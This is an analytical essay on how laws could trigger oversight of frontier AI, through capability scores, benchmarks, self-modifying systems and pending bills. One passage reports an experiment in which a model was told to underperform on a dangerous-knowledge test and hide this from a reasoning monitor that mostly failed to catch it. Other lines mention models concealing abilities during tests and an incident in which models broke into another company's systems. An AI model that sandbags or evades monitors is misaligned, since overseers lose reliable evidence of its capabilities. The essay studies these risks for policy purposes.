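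The most direct evidence came from expert-led tests on widely used, well-defended software. The experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results, but gave it no ideas. Astra broke through a web browser's defences after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also defeated an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

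OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model OpenAI had given that rating. The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Differences between the two companies' tests could have affected the results. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. A regulator who had seen only Irregular's results might well have decided that Astra was not Critical.

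OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra two days after the designation. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company judged that it now had them. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop a task, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

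The main pauses came before the designation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Among these measures, monitoring alone used computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covered.

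It is unclear how much of this the capability trigger caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the July incident, whereas the August finding about Astra led to tighter controls and more monitoring. The case is therefore good evidence that a suspected capability can lead a company to add safeguards, but weaker evidence that it can lead one to stop. The promised halt also depended on a standard that OpenAI had not yet written. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

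### Why a score is hard to write into law

Legislators could leave less room for interpretation by naming a benchmark and a score. But benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all get close to full marks and the test no longer separates them. When Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve all of its unfamiliar game-like puzzles, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

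ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning, which is not dangerous in itself, but tests of dangerous capabilities also become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify High cybersecurity capability, and thinks two of the four biology tests in the table may be saturated. Once every new model passes a quick test, the test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, which is how Anthropic ended up in its ambiguous zone. This can happen to a test while a bill that names it is still before the legislature.

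The same model can also get very different scores depending on the software used to test it. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% with the organisation's standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The standard setup let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The adapter also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. If a law had set its threshold at 80%, the choice of setup would have decided whether it covered Astra. GPT-6.2's perfect score also required a special setup, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

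A law could prescribe the test setup, but people disagree about which one is fair. In August, OpenAI published a higher ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol than ARC Prize had measured. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that testers should not use software built for the benchmark but may use general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible for comparing products, but a safety regulator would want to know what an attacker could achieve, who might build special software.

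Models can also distort their own results by behaving differently when they recognise a test, or by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this from a monitor that read its written reasoning. The monitor missed most cases, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to do this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would underperform by choice. But a low score from a model that can hide underperformance is now weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

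Under OpenAI's framework, testers should overcome sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. One way to set such a bound is to count refusals as correct answers, which works because testers can see refusals. They may not be able to tell a deliberate wrong answer from an honest mistake, and counting every wrong answer as correct would give every model a score of 100%.

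Finally, scores come late. OpenAI's staff were already working with Astra by 7 August, when the company announced its concern about the model. Developers can get an earlier warning by testing intermediate versions during training, and OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on models that it forecasts will reach Critical. But a forecast is less certain than a measurement, so using one gives up part of the advantage that capability tests have over compute.

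AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* acknowledges that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market. A score with legal force would therefore need an expiry date, or a requirement to retest the model after important changes to its scaffolding.

### Capability in the legal definition

Despite these problems, capability has one great advantage as a basis for legal coverage, which is that a capability trigger can treat two equally dangerous models alike even if one took a hundredth of the compute to train.

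The EU AI Act already lets test results help trigger regulation. Under Article 51, the test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities or impact, using seven criteria listed in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data and compute, input and output types, and number of users. One criterion covers benchmarks and other evaluations, along with the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

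This makes Annex XIII useful for catching distilled or unusually efficient models. It is a poor bright-line rule, however, because only one criterion contains a number. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For the other criteria, the Commission must weigh the evidence case by case, so a developer can't work out the result beforehand. The Commission can update the criteria, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, and a developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment.

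Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a way to score capability. They took the results of more than 30 models on four public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), difficult science (GPQA-diamond), mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval). They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to weight the benchmarks so that the weighted total captures as much of the variation between models as possible.

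A model's score is the weighted sum of its results on four benchmarks, each expressed as a fraction of 1, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for science (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). The example threshold is 0.99, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model with 50% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would score 1.14 and be covered. To save effort, any model with less than 65% on MMLU-Pro could skip the other tests.

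The formula would give developers a clear threshold, but it measures general ability, which is the AI Act's criterion, rather than any particular danger. Another weakness is that the law would not cover the hypothetical model if its GPQA-diamond score fell by five points, because its total would then be 0.97. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that some developers might make their models underperform on purpose. The researchers would forbid training on the test questions, and would let the regulator's result prevail if it was much better than the developer's with the same methods. They would also review the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and drop any benchmark on which the three most capable models come within one percentage point of the maximum.

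They also expect reputation to keep developers honest, since a low score makes a product look bad. That seems right for tests of mathematics or programming. It is less convincing for a test of weapons knowledge, where a high score attracts few customers and brings extra duties, or for a model that a company never intends to sell.

In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has published a proposal by Maldonado for a federal definition of frontier models. *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* calls on Congress to assign the definition to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. In consultation with the private sector, the testing body would define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. Maldonado points out that the threshold of 10^26 dates from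 2023, when no model on the market had reached it.

This would handle updating better than a number fixed in statute. But Maldonado wants the definition to cover models with dangerous capabilities and also to keep the category small, and these aims can conflict. As dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop, more models will have them, and a regulator will have to choose between keeping the category small and covering all the dangerous models.

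### Developers grading themselves

A more basic objection is that developers might grade themselves under any of these schemes. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose the tests, decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, set the passing scores and made the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework contains no details of the tests. Each choice may be reasonable, but a company that wanted to avoid a costly duty could make all of them in its own favour without falsifying any results.

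OpenAI has also had to interpret its own rules when critics accused it of breaking them. In February 2026, according to Nolan, critics argued that GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model rated High in cybersecurity, lacked safeguards that the framework required for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. Because the framework is voluntary, OpenAI's interpretation stood. If a statute used the same language, a regulator or a court would have to decide what it required.

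Developers that grade their own models don't always choose the lenient rating. OpenAI gave Astra the strictest rating available, although Irregular's results alone might have supported a lower one. OpenAI had reasons to be strict, including intense public attention after the July incident, but lawmakers can't assume that developers will always have such reasons.

Developers report their own compute too, but outsiders can check it against billing records. To check a capability score, an outsider has to repeat the tests with a version of the model that rarely refuses and scaffolding as good as the developer's, which takes time and skilled people. Britain's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but OpenAI notes that limited testing time restricted the depth of the analysis and that the institute could not complete its tests of the model as an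 agent. A law with a capability trigger would have to give the regulator early access to models and enough staff to run its own tests. Otherwise, the duties would depend on the developer's own results.

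## What systems can change about themselves: weights, scaffolding and hardware

A capability score can become outdated when a system rewrites its own software. A self-modification trigger avoids this problem because the change itself activates it. But AI systems alter their weights, scaffolding and hardware at different speeds and with different amounts of human help.

### Weights: a model that writes its own training data

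Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, handed part of a model's training to the model itself. Under their method, SEAL, the model writes the material for its own fine-tuning, which they call a "self-edit". To learn a new passage of text, SEAL goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. A script fine-tunes the model on this material, which produces a modified version.
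3. The script asks the modified version questions about the passage without showing it the text.
4. The script repeats this with several self-edits for each passage, and trains the original model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

The fourth step is the unusual one, since it teaches the model to write better training material. The researchers ran two rounds of it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and then compared several kinds of training on one passage at a time:

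| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before step 4 | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after step 4 | 47.0% |

The lead over GPT-4.1's notes was tiny here but grew to more than four percentage points when the model learned 200 passages at once.

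In a second experiment, a model with only a billion parameters chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It could, for instance, rotate or flip the example grids and set the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights. After practice, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so 72.5% means 29 of 40. The researchers had also picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve, and a training setup designed by people solved all of them.

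SEAL's control over its own weights is narrow. People chose the passages it learned, wrote the questions used to judge which changes were good, and built the script that applied those changes. The model also gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones.

However, the method takes little time. Each trial of a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so the 500 trials in those two rounds would take about four to six hours if run one after another.

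SEAL's strongest successor is hard to identify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found 340 on models that generate data or feedback for their own training, 69% of them posted in 2026. Self-training works well where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and less well where it can't. But Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders see only what the leading companies publish about their own work. The most advanced self-training of 2026 may well be unpublished, which would make it hard for a regulator to know how far the practice has gone.

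### Scaffolding: an agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that nobody could build a workable version until language models could write code, and that later systems replaced the proof with a test. An AI agent can't prove that a change will help because even an obvious improvement, such as an extra tool, may confuse the model that uses it.

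Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built the best-known system of this kind. They started with a simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model and two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The system then repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
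2. The parent examines the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from ordinary software engineering. For example, the agent gave itself a way to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and it learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

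The models in this experiment are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how much scaffolding can add. The evolved scaffolding also worked with a model it had not been built around. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffolding and 59.5% with the evolved scaffolding. A regulator who had tested that model only with the original scaffolding would have recorded about a third of the score it could reach with the evolved version.

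The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, and its gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the agents became better at modifying agents as well as at solving problems. The archive also mattered, because in the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before later changes raised it past that level. An inspector who reviewed only the changes that raised the score would have missed both drops.

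People still set the benchmark, the rule for picking parent agents and the model, and the system could not alter them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left rewriting the training script to future work because training a new model would have cost far too much. They confined the agents to isolated environments and recorded every change. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The strongest 2026 successor I would pick on generality is a system called DGM-Hyperagents.

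The original Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test records into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved that procedure into the code that the agent can edit, so the system can also change how it generates those instructions.

This made little difference in coding, where the new system's Polyglot score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the earlier system's. The benefit came in other fields. The new system reached 71% at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, while the original Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding, scored zero. A version that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, although the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. The new system also started from zero, but only because its first agent gave answers in the wrong format, so part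 of its gain came from learning the right format. The system therefore appears to have done some of the adapting that people had previously done for it.

This kind of work has spread quickly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffolding) cites five papers from September 2026 alone with recursive self-improvement in their titles, including one on robots. Some agents can modify themselves without a separate development phase. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

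This creates a timing problem for regulators. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that company safety frameworks tend to schedule new assessments around training. Scaffolding that an agent rewrites between two training runs may therefore go unexamined.

### Hardware: a tool that speeds up its own training

No AI system can rewire the chip it is running on, but one can help design the next chip or use existing ones more efficiently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that does both by using Google's Gemini models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores each new version. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the models then propose changes, the evaluator runs and ranks the results, and the best correct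 programs go into a database that the models draw on for their next attempts.

By May 2025, Google had these results:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| How a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training splits into smaller ones | 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% |
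| Low-level chip instructions for attention, a core calculation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU | Removed unnecessary bits, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming chip |

The second result creates a feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and sped up Gemini's training. The effect was small, however. A 23% gain in one operation shortened training by only 1%, which implies that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time. The loop was also slow, with each turn taking months. The circuit change was modest too, since standard chip-design software found the same saving independently.

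A compute trigger would not detect the training gain. Splitting up a multiplication differently doesn't change the number of operations, so the developer would report the same FLOP for a run that finished sooner. The developer could use the time saved to run more experiments.

The strongest successor to the original AlphaEvolve is the same system a year later. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now uses it regularly to design the next generation of TPUs and has built one of its more surprising circuits into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (a store of data kept close at hand) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't give a figure for how much the new circuit improves the chip, so it is hard to tell whether the feedback loop has become much stronger or only more routine.

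Google made the tool generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager there. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic used it to shorten delivery routes by about 10%. Having a tool that can improve AI training is therefore weak evidence that a company is using it for that.

### Ability, access and activity

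"Can modify itself" has at least three meanings. A system has the ability if it would succeed when given the means. It has access if someone has given it the means, such as permission to edit its code or a way to start a training run. It is active if it is changing itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how a trigger's scope depends on whether it is based on ability, access or activity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the changes, could improve an agent's code wherever people used it, so a trigger based on ability would have covered the model itself and therefore its developer, Anthropic. The model never had access to its own weights, and it had access to its own agent's code only in installations like the researchers', so a trigger based on access would have covered their installation. The activity on SWE-bench lasted about two weeks, and a trigger based on activity would have covered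 the experiment only during that time.

The evidence also differs, because establishing ability requires a capability evaluation, which is complicated by elicitation problems and sandbagging. Even a good coding test might not measure an agent's capacity to improve itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) discusses earlier work which found that an agent's current score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. That work therefore estimated the potential from the performance of the agent's descendants.

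Access is easier to check, because an inspector can see which accounts may edit which files. But an administrator can change those permissions in minutes, and anyone who downloads an open model has full access to its weights. Records of activity show what changed and when, if the developer keeps them, but only after the change has happened. For a light duty such as notifying a regulator, access looks like the best compromise, because it comes before the activity and doesn't require predicting what the model will be able to do.

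### Changing oneself and building a successor

Each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of its code, and the original stays in the archive, so strictly speaking the system does not change itself. After 80 cycles it has produced a family of descendants. Zweiger and colleagues also describe a variant of SEAL in which a separate "teacher" model writes the training material for a "student". The procedure would be almost the same, but no model would write its own training material.

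In the research literature, whether an agent modifies itself or another agent is a design choice. *Mendel Gödel Machine* explains that in older systems one agent designs others without changing itself, whereas self-improving coding agents narrow the gap between designer and design. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that eliminates this gap, as the best version so far takes over improving the next. A legal test that applied only when a system edits "itself" could therefore depend on how the developer had arranged the files. A more sensible test would be whether the new version inherits the changes and takes over the old version's work.

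Speed is still a good reason to keep the distinction. A successor with new weights usually needs a large training run, which takes weeks or months and gives people several chances to stop it, while an agent can rewrite its scaffolding in an afternoon. A rule about successors can therefore require notice before training begins, but a rule about scaffolding may have to rely on limits set in advance.

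### Bounded and recursive improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of improvement that often share a name. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard, and the gains eventually level off. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, with no fixed external reference. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern the bounded kind.

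The systems above are mostly bounded. SEAL learns to write better training material, but people supply the questions used to evaluate it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at editing its own code, but its procedure for suggesting edits and its benchmark are fixed. DGM-Hyperagents comes closest to recursive self-improvement because it can edit that procedure, although in the main experiments people still fixed the tests and the rule for picking parents.

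Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the improver, the part of a system that makes changes, had itself become better at making them. They froze the improver, let it produce up to 50 new agents for the unfamiliar task of grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, and recorded how much better the best one was than the starting agent. The original improver typically achieved no gain. Improvers that had developed on paper review and robotics achieved a large gain, partly because of practices they had developed earlier, such as keeping a memory and tracking performance. This is evidence that an improver can get better at improving agents, though Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that it does not establish self-accelerating or unbounded improvement.

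A regulator would struggle to tell the two kinds apart early on. Suppose the first round of changes adds one unit of improvement. The later rounds might each add 10% less than the round before, the same amount, or 10% more:

| Each round's gain | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| Stays the same | 3.0 | 30 |
| Grows by 10% | 3.3 | 164 |

After three rounds, ordinary benchmark noise could hide the difference. By the time the difference is obvious, most of the improvement in the third case is still to come, but there may be little time left to act.

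*Audit the Scaffold* proposes examining what an agent can change rather than its performance curve. Self-revision levels off if the set of possible changes stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. By this test, giving an agent a new tool or access to its training code could matter more than a jump in its score. The evidence is still thin. AI coding levels off in the paper's data, but so did the work of human programmers before they had AI tools, so the data can't show that a fixed set of changes is the cause.

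### Five hard examples

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development. The simplest rule would cover any system that can change its own weights, scaffolding or hardware. Five examples show how this rule would work in practice.

Suppose a student downloads a small open model with a billion parameters and uses a fine-tuning script to set up something like SEAL on a single machine. The model is now changing its own weights, so the rule covers it. If the student instead used a 7-billion-parameter model and ran 500 trials, training on 10,000 tokens in each, the self-modification would take about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, nearly 50 million times less than the EU threshold. If the ability to self-modify is enough to trigger the rule, it covers the model even without the script, since anyone could write one.

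Every night, a scheduled job retrains a shop's recommender on the day's clicks. The recommender's own suggestions influenced those clicks, so it helps produce the data that changes its weights, and no person approves each update. It meets a literal reading of the rule, just as SEAL does. But it can't do AI research and will not design a better recommender, though recommenders can cause other kinds of harm.

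When a personal assistant records its user's preference for morning trains in a memory file, it is modifying itself, because memory is part of the scaffolding. Chen and colleagues point out that such changes can accumulate indefinitely. A blanket exemption for memory would be a mistake, because an agent can also use memory to store better methods of working. Persistent memory was one of the improvements that DGM-Hyperagents made to its own process.

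Suppose a frontier model writes much of the software that will train its successor, and the company then retires the older model. That model had no access to its own weights, and the company didn't let it edit the scaffolding it ran in. A literal self-modification rule doesn't cover this case because the model itself hasn't changed. But this case matters most to a regulator worried about recursive self-improvement, because each model could help produce a more capable one.

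The fourth example is close to current practice. *Audit the Scaffold* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026. That codebase contains more than training software, and the figure doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did. Chen and colleagues note that people still choose the research directions.

Adding "or builds its successor" would catch this case but also cause new false alarms. A small firm that uses a coding assistant to update its customer-service bot might trigger the rule, especially if the same model powers both. The drafter would have to say how much of the work a system must do to count as the builder.

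Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes a system that produced layouts for three generations of TPUs. AlphaChip only arranges components and could not write a training script. Whether it changes "its own" hardware depends on whether anyone later runs it on those chips, which is a strange basis for a legal duty. The chips make AI development faster, but they take long enough to manufacture for a regulator to notice.

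The literal rule therefore covers the student, the shop and the personal assistant, leaves the chip designer uncertain, and misses the frontier developer.

### A narrower test

Supporters of a self-modification trigger can reasonably reply that nobody has to apply the rule literally. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only when a system makes durable changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, its ability to modify itself compounds from one version to the next, and people have only limited control over the process. A regulatory trigger could similarly cover only changes that are substantial, unsupervised and lasting. "Substantial" is easier to apply than "compounding", because compounding can take a long time to show.

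If the test also covers successors, it sorts the five examples much better:

| System | Substantial? | Unsupervised? | Lasting? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open model with a script | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nightly recommender | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent with a memory file | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Frontier model writing training code | Yes | Depends on the review | Yes | Depends on the review |
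| Chip-designing model | Possibly | No, engineers check the design | Yes | No |

"Substantial" needs a measure, and the obvious one is how much more the system can do after the change. This again requires capability evaluations, but easier ones, because comparing two versions on the same test avoids some arguments about what the score means. The measure also has to be cumulative, because a rule applied to each change separately might never be triggered. Twelve successive improvements that each cut training time by 1% would together cut it by about 11%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points from a series of small edits to its tools.

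The purpose of the improvement also matters. A Stanford Law School article describes a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight, and suggests that the agent may meet all three conditions. That is a reasonable concern for the company's directors, whose legal duties are the subject of the article. A regulator concerned with catastrophic harm would want "substantial" to refer to dangerous abilities or AI research, not delivery times.

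The hardest word to define is "unsupervised". Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases: a person reviews each change, a person audits the results of an automatic process and decides what to deploy, or there is no human review at all. The frontier developer in the fourth example could truthfully call its process supervised if an engineer approves every piece of code. But an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written changes a day may not understand most of them. If any approval counts as supervision, the narrower test will fail to cover this developer, as the literal rule did. If only a thorough review counts, a regulator will have to judge how carefully the company's staff read the code.

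## How laws and bills word a self-improvement trigger

Regulators of medical devices already decide how much review a software change needs. Monthly retraining on new scans may improve an algorithm that reads heart scans, but it may also make the algorithm worse for some patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union both let makers describe future changes before a product goes on sale. American bills on frontier AI mostly take other approaches, from measuring self-improvement to banning it.

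### Changes approved in advance

Ordinarily, a company that changes a medical device on the American market must apply to the FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that learns, this could mean a new application after every retraining. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again.

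FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software contain:

- a description of each planned modification, specific enough for the company to test it;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating and releasing new versions, including the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Suppose a hospital alarm detects when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to reduce false alarms, and a new version can go straight to hospitals as long as it misses no more real emergencies than the old one. If the maker discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to sell it for that purpose, it has to return to the FDA, because the plan covers only false alarms. It would generally have to return to change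 the plan, too.

The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that staff install. Nobody has to approve each change, because the FDA has already reviewed the limits and the tests.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling the system and again after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined beforehand and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs.

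The main difference is that the FDA reviews an American company's plan, whereas many providers of high-risk systems in the EU carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An EU provider that describes its future changes broadly could therefore avoid many later assessments, at least until a regulator examines the file.

Change control plans would be harder to write for frontier models, which are general-purpose and have no agreed measure of success. An alarm has one purpose and an agreed measure, so its maker can roughly predict what retraining will do. Some of the most valuable discoveries in AI research were also unplanned.

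But a developer can set limits in a plan without predicting results. The developer might let an agent rewrite its own prompts and tools in an isolated environment, forbid it to edit training code or monitoring software, and require a review whenever a new version outperforms the last reviewed one by more than a set margin. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrote its own scaffolding, ran under some of these restrictions. If the trigger fires when a system departs from its plan, nobody has to decide whether the permitted changes amount to recursive self-improvement.

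### The EU Code of Practice

The rules on substantial modification apply to systems with a high-risk use. A Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, covers general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

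Self-improvement appears twice in that chapter. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, and the code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI systems as possible sources of that risk. A separate list of capabilities for developers to consider includes the abilities to self-improve, to modify or create other AI systems, and to automate AI research. A developer must therefore consider these issues even if its model only builds successors and never changes itself.

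Neither passage works as a trigger on its own. A model comes under the chapter because of its training compute or a decision by the Commission. Under the code, the developer then measures the model's abilities, compares them with risk tiers it has defined, and decides whether the risk is acceptable, subject to oversight by the Commission's AI Office.

The code also requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office if the developer has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more inference have made the model materially more capable. This should cover an agent that rewrites its own scaffolding, provided the developer notices what the new scaffolding lets the agent do.

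### The American proposals compared

The table sorts the American proposals by whether they fire on ability, access or activity.

| Proposal | Fires on | Who measures | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training compute, with ability in its definition of superintelligence | Department of Energy | Mandatory testing before deployment | In the Senate since September 2025 |
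| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing automatic; tracks ability and activity | Federal evaluators, partly from developers' figures | Information for the government | In the House since August 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Activity | A new federal agency and auditors inside laboratories | Ban until safeguards exist and the agency approves | Planned as of late September 2026 |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Activity and access | Developers report, independent evaluators check | Limits on compute and a wait before internal use | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
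| McNerney's moratorium (California) | Activity | Outside evaluators, under a companion bill | Temporary pause | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Amodei's waiting period | Access, once a model is much stronger | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Proposal for legislation |

The two federal bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

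### Self-modification inside a definition

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, included self-modification in the definition of artificial superintelligence in their 2025 bill. To meet the definition, an AI must have all of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad goals.
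- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly let it escape human control.

Because an AI must meet all three conditions, self-modification alone is never enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code, but it was far from matching people across most domains. An AI that met the other two conditions, however, could program at least as well as most professionals and work unattended for long periods. It could "potentially" modify itself in a way that "might plausibly" weaken human control, so the self-modification condition would exclude very little.

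The definition also doesn't decide who has to comply, because the bill covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the state laws. They would have to submit their systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for signs of loss of control and help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence. By comparison, the AI Kill Switch Act, which selects developers by computing cost and revenue, would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million for ignoring a shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

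In the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, deployment means giving people outside the company access to the system. A developer that used an untested model only to build the next one would not be deploying it, so the bill's main sanction would not apply to the activity that most concerns people worried about recursive self-improvement.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would use an AI's abilities as the trigger. According to the news site Common Dreams, it would ban the creation of AI that can surpass human cognition and performance, and prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. The ban would apply whether a model improved itself or people improved it. But a regulator would have to establish what the model can do, which is difficult when models can hide their abilities during tests.

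### Measurement without a mandate

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gather evidence before anyone sets a limit. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the bill after the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also cite a statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees supporting tools to slow automated AI development.

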